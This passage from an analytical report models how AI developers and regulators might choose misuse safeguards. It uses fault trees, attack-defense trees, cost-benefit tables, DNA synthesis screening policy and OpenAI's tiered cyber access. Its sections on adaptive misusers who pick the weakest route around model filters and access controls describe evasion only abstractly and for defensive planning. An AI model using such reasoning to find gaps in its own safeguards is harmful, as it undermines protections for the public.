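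The advantage depended on the controller having seen similar faults before. A version designed to keep unsafe changes below 5% kept them to 1.9% on the main test, but the rate was 16% and 26% on two types of fault left out of its training. On questions about financial tables, the independent source didn't help, apparently because the small models couldn't reliably judge answers from either source. Zheng and colleagues didn't test faults that an adversary had caused.

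### Misusers who choose their route

A fault tree treats failures as chance events, but misusers look for the weakest point. Security researchers have adapted fault trees to this problem as attack trees. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces these back to a 1991 method that clearly resembles fault trees. In an attack tree, the attacker's goal replaces the top event, and the gates work the same way. Attack-defense trees also include the defender's countermeasures.

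Suppose a misuser has two routes to a harm, each of which succeeds with probability 0.1, and can improve the odds only by picking the better route. The developer can cut either route's probability of success to 0.01.

| Routes improved | Success if the misuser picks the better route | Success if the misuser tries both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| One | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.0199 |

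Improving the safeguards on only one route gains nothing against a misuser who can choose either route, because the other is still open. But improving both makes the developer ten times safer, so the two improvements are an extreme case of complements. A ranking that evaluates options one at a time gives each improvement a value of zero, so a developer who follows it buys neither.

An attack-defense tree avoids the mistake by carrying combinations up the tree. The analyst starts with each failure and lists what the developer could spend on it and how likely the misuser would then be to succeed. For the filter in the running example, the list is (0, 0.1) and (4, 0.02), with costs in millions of dollars a year. The lists are then combined at each gate:

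- **At an AND gate**, add the costs and multiply the probabilities.
- **At an OR gate**, add the costs and keep the higher probability, since that is the route the misuser will choose.
- **After each gate**, delete any pair if another costs no more and leaves the misuser no better off.

The ordinary route gets the pairs (0, 0.05), (3, 0.025), (4, 0.01) and (7, 0.005). The vetted route has (0, 0.01) and (1, 0.002). Combining them at the OR gate and then including the external bottleneck leaves five efficient defences:

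| Portfolio | Cost, $ million a year | Risk if the misuser picks the best route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0.0100 |
| a | 3 | 0.0050 |
| f | 4 | 0.0020 |
| f, a, v | 8 | 0.0010 |
| f, a, b, v | 14 | 0.0005 |

The portfolios {f, v} and {f, b, v} are no longer on the list. Once the developer has the stricter filter, both routes let help through with probability 0.01. Adding only identity verification or only hardened vetted accounts then does not reduce the risk, but adding both halves it.

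The method is this simple because each failure appears only once in the tree. Kordy and colleagues explain that most calculations on a true tree take time proportional to its size, but can become much slower when branches share parts. If one safeguard protected several branches, adding up the costs would also count its cost more than once.

The risks in the table are lower than those from the fault tree because the misuser tries only one route per attempt. These lower figures shouldn't reassure the developer. If V comes from past attempts, when few misusers bothered with vetted accounts, it may be far too low once the ordinary route becomes harder. The fault tree gives the right answer for a misuser who can try every route with no added effort or risk. Most real misusers are probably somewhere between these two cases, since each try takes time and risks detection.

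*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models an attacker who tries one control at a time, sees whether it worked, and may switch routes after a failure. Each try takes time, success is worth less the later it comes, and repeated failures eventually lock the attacker out of a control. The defender divides a fixed amount of delay among the controls. The total is fixed because delay also burdens legitimate users.

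Tan and colleagues prove that the attacker's best plan is to score each available control by the chance of defeating it, the time that would take and what it would open up, and always try the control with the highest score. A computer can find the scores without listing every possible plan, and the defender can then adjust the delays to minimise what the best plan achieves.

In one example, the attacker can use a slow control that always works or take a first step that opens 20 quick alternatives, each with a 10% chance of working. An analyst who draws these alternatives as 20 separate routes, each with its own first step, expects the attacker to choose the slow control, which is worth 0.08. The best plan is worth 0.18, more than twice as much. However, each control's chance of failing depends only on earlier tries at that control, so the developer would still have to test shared causes of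 failure separately.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) also shows that assuming a simple attacker can weaken a defence. In a network with many redundant routes, the attacker succeeded with probability 0.09 against the best placement of defences and 0.275 against a placement based on the shortest path. The best placement concentrated defences at points that several routes shared. In the running example, the external bottleneck is such a point, but it is expensive at $6 million.

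Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows each control's delay and chance of success. *Integrating Adversarial Risk Analysis in Cyber Resilience Assessment* (Rajala, 2026) instead uses probability distributions to represent the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs, and calculates from them how likely each attack is. The approach produced lists of efficient defences for a water utility and a nursing home, but Rajala found the parameters hard to choose. A developer with little evidence about misusers could more easily run two simple models, one in which the misuser picks a single route and one in which the misuser tries them all, and look for a portfolio that does well in both.

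### Keeping the options that survive

Even good test data leave a lot of uncertainty. Toppila and Salo (2012), in *Prioritizing Failure Events in Fault Tree Analysis Using Interval-valued Probability Estimates*, note that 20 failures in 1,000 independent trials give a 95% confidence interval from 0.012 to 0.031. If a red team succeeded in 20 of 1,000 independent attempts on the stricter filter, the estimate of F would be 0.02, but the residual risk of f, a, v could be from 0.0010 to 0.0019.

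The developer can test its choice as follows:

1. Write down a low, a best and a high value for the effect and price of every option, including the loss per false block.
2. Add changes to the tree itself, such as a shared cause or a misuser who picks the best route.
3. For each case, select the whole portfolio again. Recalculating the risk of the original choice isn't enough, because a different portfolio may now be better.
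4. Order the options that stay in the best portfolio throughout.
5. For each option that comes and goes, find the value at which it drops out, and measure that input before buying.

The table applies this to budgets of $8 million and $11 million. Each row changes one thing from the original estimates, and ties go to the cheaper portfolio.

| Change | Best for 8 | Residual risk | Best for 11 | Residual risk |
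| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | f, a, v | 0.0014 | f, b, v | 0.0012 |
| Shared cause with probability 0.01 | f, a, v | 0.0034 | f, b, v | 0.0022 |
| Misuser picks the best route | f, a, v | 0.0010 | f, a, v | 0.0010 |
| V is 0.03, and v cuts it to 0.006 | f, a, v | 0.0022 | f, b, v | 0.0016 |
| f cuts F only to 0.05 | f, a, v | 0.0029 | a, b, v | 0.0027 |
| b cuts B only to 0.15 | f, a, v | 0.0014 | f, a, v | 0.0014 |
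| A false block costs $5, so f costs 16 | b, v | 0.0052 | a, b, v | 0.0027 |

Hardened vetted accounts are in every portfolio in the table, so the developer can order them now, even though the failure of vetted accounts has the lowest Fussell-Vesely importance of the four. With a budget of 8, the stricter filter stays in the best portfolio in every case tested except when false blocks cost more than about $2.33 each, which pushes the filter's price above the whole budget. The developer estimates a loss of $1 per block, and should find out whether the true loss could be above $2.33 before committing to the filter.

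Changing one input at a time can miss bad combinations. When there are more options, the developer can vary all the inputs at random, as Losoi did for the reactor system. Related inputs should vary together. For instance, if the filter is weaker than expected, a second filter built from the same training data probably will be too. For inputs known only as ranges, Toppila and Salo later developed an optimisation model that uses the ranges directly.

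When no portfolio is best in every case, the developer can compare each one's worst case. With a budget of $11 million, {f, a, v} leaves up to 55% more risk than the best portfolio in the cases where f is affordable. {f, b, v} leaves at most 29% more, when the external bottleneck improves only half as much as planned. A developer who has the $11 million and no better use for the last $3 million should therefore choose {f, b, v}.

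## How developers and regulators would choose differently

So far the developer in the running example has counted only harms done with its own model. A regulator has to count everyone's costs and harms, so it can start from the same fault tree and choose a very different portfolio.

### How much a harm has to cost

Cost-benefit analysis replaces the fixed budget with a price on harm. The table lists options in the order they become worth buying as that price rises, and each row assumes the developer already has the options above it. As before, the figures are illustrative and assume 10 attempts a year.

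| Option | Cost, $ million a year | Harms prevented a year | Worth buying if a harm costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f: stricter filter | 4 | 0.0792 | $51 million |
| v: hardened vetted accounts | 1 | 0.0158 | $63 million |
| a: identity verification | 3 | 0.0100 | $301 million |
| b: stronger external bottleneck | 6 | 0.0070 | $858 million |

Suppose a harm costs society $1 billion, but the developer bears only a tenth of that, through lawsuits and lost customers. At $100 million per harm, the developer buys only safeguards f and v, though all four would be best for society. Leaving out a and b saves the developer $9 million a year, but the additional expected harm costs society $17 million.

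Some of the costs also fall on other people. Users bear $3 million of f's $4 million cost, and the developer pays the rest. A developer that ignored its users' losses could therefore make its filter too strict. With f and v in place, cutting F by another percentage point would save society about $10 million a year in expected harm and the developer about $1 million. If the cut meant wrongly blocking another 1.5% of requests, users would lose $15 million, but the developer would still gain. In practice, some of those users would leave and stop paying the developer, so it would bear part of the loss.

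Harms done with other companies' models make a much bigger difference. Suppose that, besides the 10 attempts a year that use the developer's own models, 40 use other developers' models, at the baseline risk of 0.0119 per attempt. Options f, a and v have no effect on those 40, but b halves the risk of all 50. If bought first, b prevents 0.2975 harms a year, so it becomes the best purchase per dollar and is worth buying once a harm costs more than about $20 million. If f, a and v have already been bought, b is still worth buying once a harm costs more than about $24 million. For a developer that counts only its own 10 attempts, that last threshold is $858 million.

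The other developers have the same reason not to pay. If five similar developers each had f, a and v, b would be worth $6 million to the group once a harm cost more than about $172 million. Each would still prefer the other four to pay, so b is a good candidate for joint funding or a legal requirement.

### Which models a safeguard covers

| | Filter | Access control | External bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
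| Who pays | The developer | The developer, plus applicants' time | Suppliers, their customers and taxpayers |
| Who loses usefulness | Anyone whose request looks dangerous | People who fail the checks or don't apply | Researchers whose orders are delayed or refused |
| Models covered | The developer's own hosted models | The developer's own hosted models | All models, including downloaded ones |
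| Time to change | Days or weeks | Days for one account, months for a programme | Months or years |

The third row matters most for models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Only the external bottleneck still works once people have their own copy. They can run the model without the filter, and the developer can't cut them off by suspending their accounts. Even if the developer checks identities before the download, one person who passes can share the file with everyone else.

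Safeguards on one model may also lead misusers to switch to another. Suppose there are no other outside attempts, but buying f, a and v makes half of the developer's 10 misusers switch to an unprotected model that helps them just as much. The expected number of harms would fall from 0.119 to 0.066 a year, rather than to 0.014 if nobody switched. From its own records, the developer would estimate only about 0.007, because they wouldn't include harms done with the other model. The threshold for b would fall from $858 million to about $180 million.

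OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that AI with advanced cyber abilities will almost certainly become available worldwide as competitors adapt and open-source alternatives improve. If that is right, filters and access controls mainly give defenders time, and their value depends on how defenders use it.

### DNA synthesis screening

The example's external bottleneck is the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make custom DNA can check the customer, the ordered sequence, or both. The US made this compulsory for part of the market on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, explains the new rules. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers have to:

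- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. They must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

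These penalties wouldn't deter a misuser who has no federal grant, because privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals aren't covered. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. The policy therefore lowers B mainly to the extent that suppliers go further than it requires.

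*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that many benchtop machines are already in use, that the policy encourages trade-ins but doesn't require them, and that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. At least one free system screens orders of 30 nucleotides, so the 50-nucleotide limit isn't a technical one.

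*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), a report arguing for mandatory screening, cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. This matches the example's B of 0.2, but using it as B would be a mistake because it leaves out dangerous orders that screening misses, and because misusers don't pick suppliers at random.

How much screening helps depends on how the misuser chooses a provider. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of providers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose exactly 80% screen and 90% of those catch the order. A misuser who picks one provider at random then gets through with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. One who can try three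 providers without consequences gets through with probability 0.63, and one who knows which provider doesn't screen gets through every time. This is a good reason for another Sentinel Bio target, keeping bad actors from easily finding out which providers might let an order through. It is also a good reason to report flagged orders to the authorities, because each refusal then makes the next try riskier for the misuser.

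Screening seems fairly cheap. Hovde and colleagues report that free software exists and that the expensive part is having skilled people review ambiguous orders. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists they interviewed said the biggest burden was uncertainty about what counts as good enough screening. Suppliers don't know how much to invest, and customers lose time because they can't tell which orders will be flagged or what paperwork will clear them. A clear rule could therefore reduce the burden of screening as well as increase coverage. But it could also shift some of that burden elsewhere. According to 王, Esvelt thinks the new policy will add a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

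Hovde and colleagues take their benefit estimate from a UK analysis, which found that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Screening would therefore still cover its cost if the benefits were overestimated by a factor of up to 3.5. That leaves some room for error, but not much when the benefit depends on the probability of a man-made pandemic. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which Sentinel Bio commissioned, compares voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding and mandatory rules across the EU.

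AI developers can't run the screening themselves, but they can push for it. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for laws that require it. Supporting such laws is a very cheap way for a developer to get something like b, because others pay for most of it. Leaders of US companies that make DNA also signed. Companies that already screen would benefit because a law would impose the same cost on their competitors.

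The main drawback is delay. The White House issued the November policy 15 months after the deadline set by the executive order behind it, and the policy won't be in full force until October 2027. A future administration could revise it, and NIST's work depends on funding. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to private buyers. With 50 attempts a year and no other new safeguards, each year without b adds about 0.3 expected harms. A developer can tighten a filter in the meantime, but only for its own model.

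Other countries also matter, because a misuser may be able to order from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell to the US market, even without a treaty. The European Commission has included gene synthesis screening in proposed biotechnology legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group.

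### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Trusted Access for Cyber is an access control that sets how strict a filter each user faces. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels as of May. In one example, a user asks for working code that exploits a published software flaw, to test a fix. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refuses. The version for vetted defenders writes the code but won't run it against a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group, does both. OpenAI said this first Cyber model was mainly more permissive, not much more capable.

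The programme is now part of a larger one called Daybreak. Its Blue tier reduces refusals for defensive work. The Red tier, for more advanced work, needs separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November, it limited the model to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber*).

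OpenAI pays for vetting and monitoring, and it has also promised $1 billion to get Daybreak to defenders, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. Users lose time and flexibility. A help page that OpenAI published in June says that approval isn't automatic and that applicants may have to describe their organisation and planned work. Approved users still get some refusals. At first, they also had to keep the access for internal work, so a security firm couldn't build it into a product for its clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* announces that approved partners can now use the models in products and managed services.

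That should help the small hospitals and water utilities that OpenAI thinks can't run such models themselves. It also gives more people access to the permissive models, which would raise V in the running example. OpenAI's response resembles option v. Since June, it has required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account protection. Organisations can instead attest that their logins resist phishing.

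Suppose the developer in the example has f and v and doubles its number of vetted users, which doubles V from 0.002 to 0.004 and adds about 0.004 harms a year. If the new users recover $1 million of lost usefulness, the expansion is worthwhile as long as a harm costs less than about $253 million. A developer that bears $100 million per harm would go ahead, but a regulator that counts the full $1 billion would object. The regulator would drop its objection if the new users' defensive work prevented just 0.003 harms a year, including harms done with other companies' models. OpenAI justifies the programme by this kind of benefit, and the programme gives priority to defenders whose work protects thousands or millions of other people.

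Access controls are also quick to adjust. OpenAI says the changes it can make after launch include stricter blocking, lower quotas, new login checks and removing access altogether. These measures work only on models it hosts, and only if it notices the misuse.

### Three rules for a regulator

A regulator usually sets a rule and lets the company choose its own safeguards. The table applies three such rules to the example, again assuming 10 attempts a year, none of them from outside.

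| Rule | Setting | What the developer buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed risk limit | At most 0.0024 per attempt | f, v |
| Price on harm | $100 million | f, v |
| Price on harm | $1 billion | f, a, b, v |
| British test | $100 million, disproportion factor 3 | f, v |
| British test | $100 million, disproportion factor 10 | f, a, b, v |

**A fixed risk limit** is the easiest rule to explain. It protects the public whether or not protection is profitable, and nobody has to put a price on lives. For catastrophic harms, it is also the only one of the three rules that directly forbids a release when no affordable safeguard is good enough.

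It works less well when estimates are poor. Options f and v only just meet the limit of 0.0024. If F were 0.021 instead of 0.02, the risk would be about 0.0025, which exceeds the limit. A red team would struggle to tell those two values of F apart, as the interval for 20 successes in 1,000 attempts showed. A company close to the limit therefore has a strong incentive to choose favourable assumptions.

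A limit per attempt also doesn't account for the number of attempts. Five developers that each meet the limit, with 10 attempts each, would together cause 0.12 expected harms a year, about as many as one developer with no new safeguards. Because the limit applies to each developer's own model, it doesn't count b's effect on other developers' models.

**A price per unit of risk avoided** could be charged as a fee on estimated risk or imposed as liability after a harm. At $1 billion per harm, a developer with f and v would pay a fee of about $24 million a year. Spending another $9 million on a and b would cut that fee by $17 million. The fee adjusts to scale without a new rule. For a developer with 100 attempts a year, b would be worth buying above $86 million per harm rather than $858 million. To set the fee, a regulator would still need a defensible estimate of each company's risk.

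Under liability, the regulator doesn't need to make an estimate in advance, but liability fails for the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a pandemic would cost $1 trillion and the company is worth $50 billion. The company would still buy all four options, but it would turn down a further safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the remaining risk. That safeguard would reduce society's expected losses by about $3.5 billion a year, but the company's by only about $175 million.

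**The British test** requires whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a miner's death, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A simple version requires any option that costs no more than a chosen factor times its benefit. At $100 million per harm, adding a to f and v costs 3.006 times its benefit, so a factor of 3 doesn't quite require it. Adding b after that costs about 8.6 times its benefit, so a factor of 10 requires both a and b.

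The test has the advantage that the company must justify not buying a safeguard, and the factor leaves a margin for benefits that the estimate missed. A factor of 10 has the same effect here as counting the nine-tenths of the harm that the developer doesn't bear. However, no single factor is correct. A company will argue for 2 and its critics for 10, and here the choice determines whether the company spends $5 million or $14 million. The test also can't rule out a dangerous activity if every further precaution is impractical, however high the risk. At $1 trillion per harm, the developer would buy everything on the list and still leave an expected loss of $7 billion a year. The test would also need to set an upper limit on risk or include not releasing the model as an option.

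Nuclear regulators have reason to be wary of relying on one rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations on Performing Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making* describes early safety rules that emphasized the worst events most and didn't give balanced protection. It recommends combining engineering rules, calculated risk, cost-benefit analysis and other factors to reach the highest level of safety reasonably achievable. It also warns that calculated risk never gives a complete picture. AI regulators have even less data than nuclear regulators, so a sensible mix would be a hard limit for risks nobody should accept and a disproportion test below it. They would also have to arrange shared safeguards like b separately, since neither rule gives a single developer enough reason to buy them.

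### What the rules on frontier AI require

Current rules on the most advanced models most resemble the fixed limit, except that companies largely set the limit themselves. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that follow it define the level of systemic risk they will accept, leave a safety margin and apply measures in proportion to the risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Neither puts a price on harm or gives a formula for weighing a safeguard's cost against its benefit.

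The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's attempt to satisfy both. It covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. If it does deploy the model, it has to write down why the risk is acceptable and what might make that judgement wrong.

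"Proportionate" here means proportionate to the level of risk, so a more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards. If it meant proportionate to cost, a company could skip a safeguard that costs far more than the harm it prevents. OpenAI's framework sorts models into tiers by what they can do, but it doesn't state an acceptable probability of harm. Two companies could both follow such a framework, one with f and v and the other with all four options, and an outsider would have no number to show which was right.

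Under a cost test using the example's invented figures, a harm at the $1 billion threshold is just costly enough to justify all four options, because b becomes worth buying at $858 million. To check proportionality, a regulator could ask each company for the same table, including the options it rejected and what a harm would have to cost to justify them.

### Whether to put a price on catastrophe

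Many people object to such calculations because they expect companies to use them as an excuse to spend too little. A safeguard's cost appears in this year's accounts, but nobody sees the catastrophe it prevented. The company that would have to pay for the safeguard also usually makes the estimates, and anything it leaves out of the tree counts as zero.

The running example supports this objection. With the shared cause from the previous section and no outside attempts, the threshold for b after the other three options falls from $858 million to $355 million. Counting 40 outside attempts without the shared cause lowers it to $24 million. A regulator who valued a harm at $500 million and trusted the original tree would have rejected b, and either correction would have reversed the decision. Leaving out shared causes or victims makes the last safeguard look less worthwhile than it is, but overlooking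 a route around the safeguards makes a filter look better than it is.

Refusing to set a price on harm doesn't remove the trade-off. A regulator that requires f and v but not a has made a choice that makes sense only if a harm costs between $63 million and $301 million. It may never have discussed that range and might be embarrassed to defend it in public. Outsiders can't tell, for instance, what value Anthropic put on safety when it restricted Fable 5. Setting a rule without a price can also send money to the wrong place. 王 reports that Gronvall, who considers DNA screening necessary, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Without a common measure, it is hard to say whether the next $6 million should go to those measures or to b.
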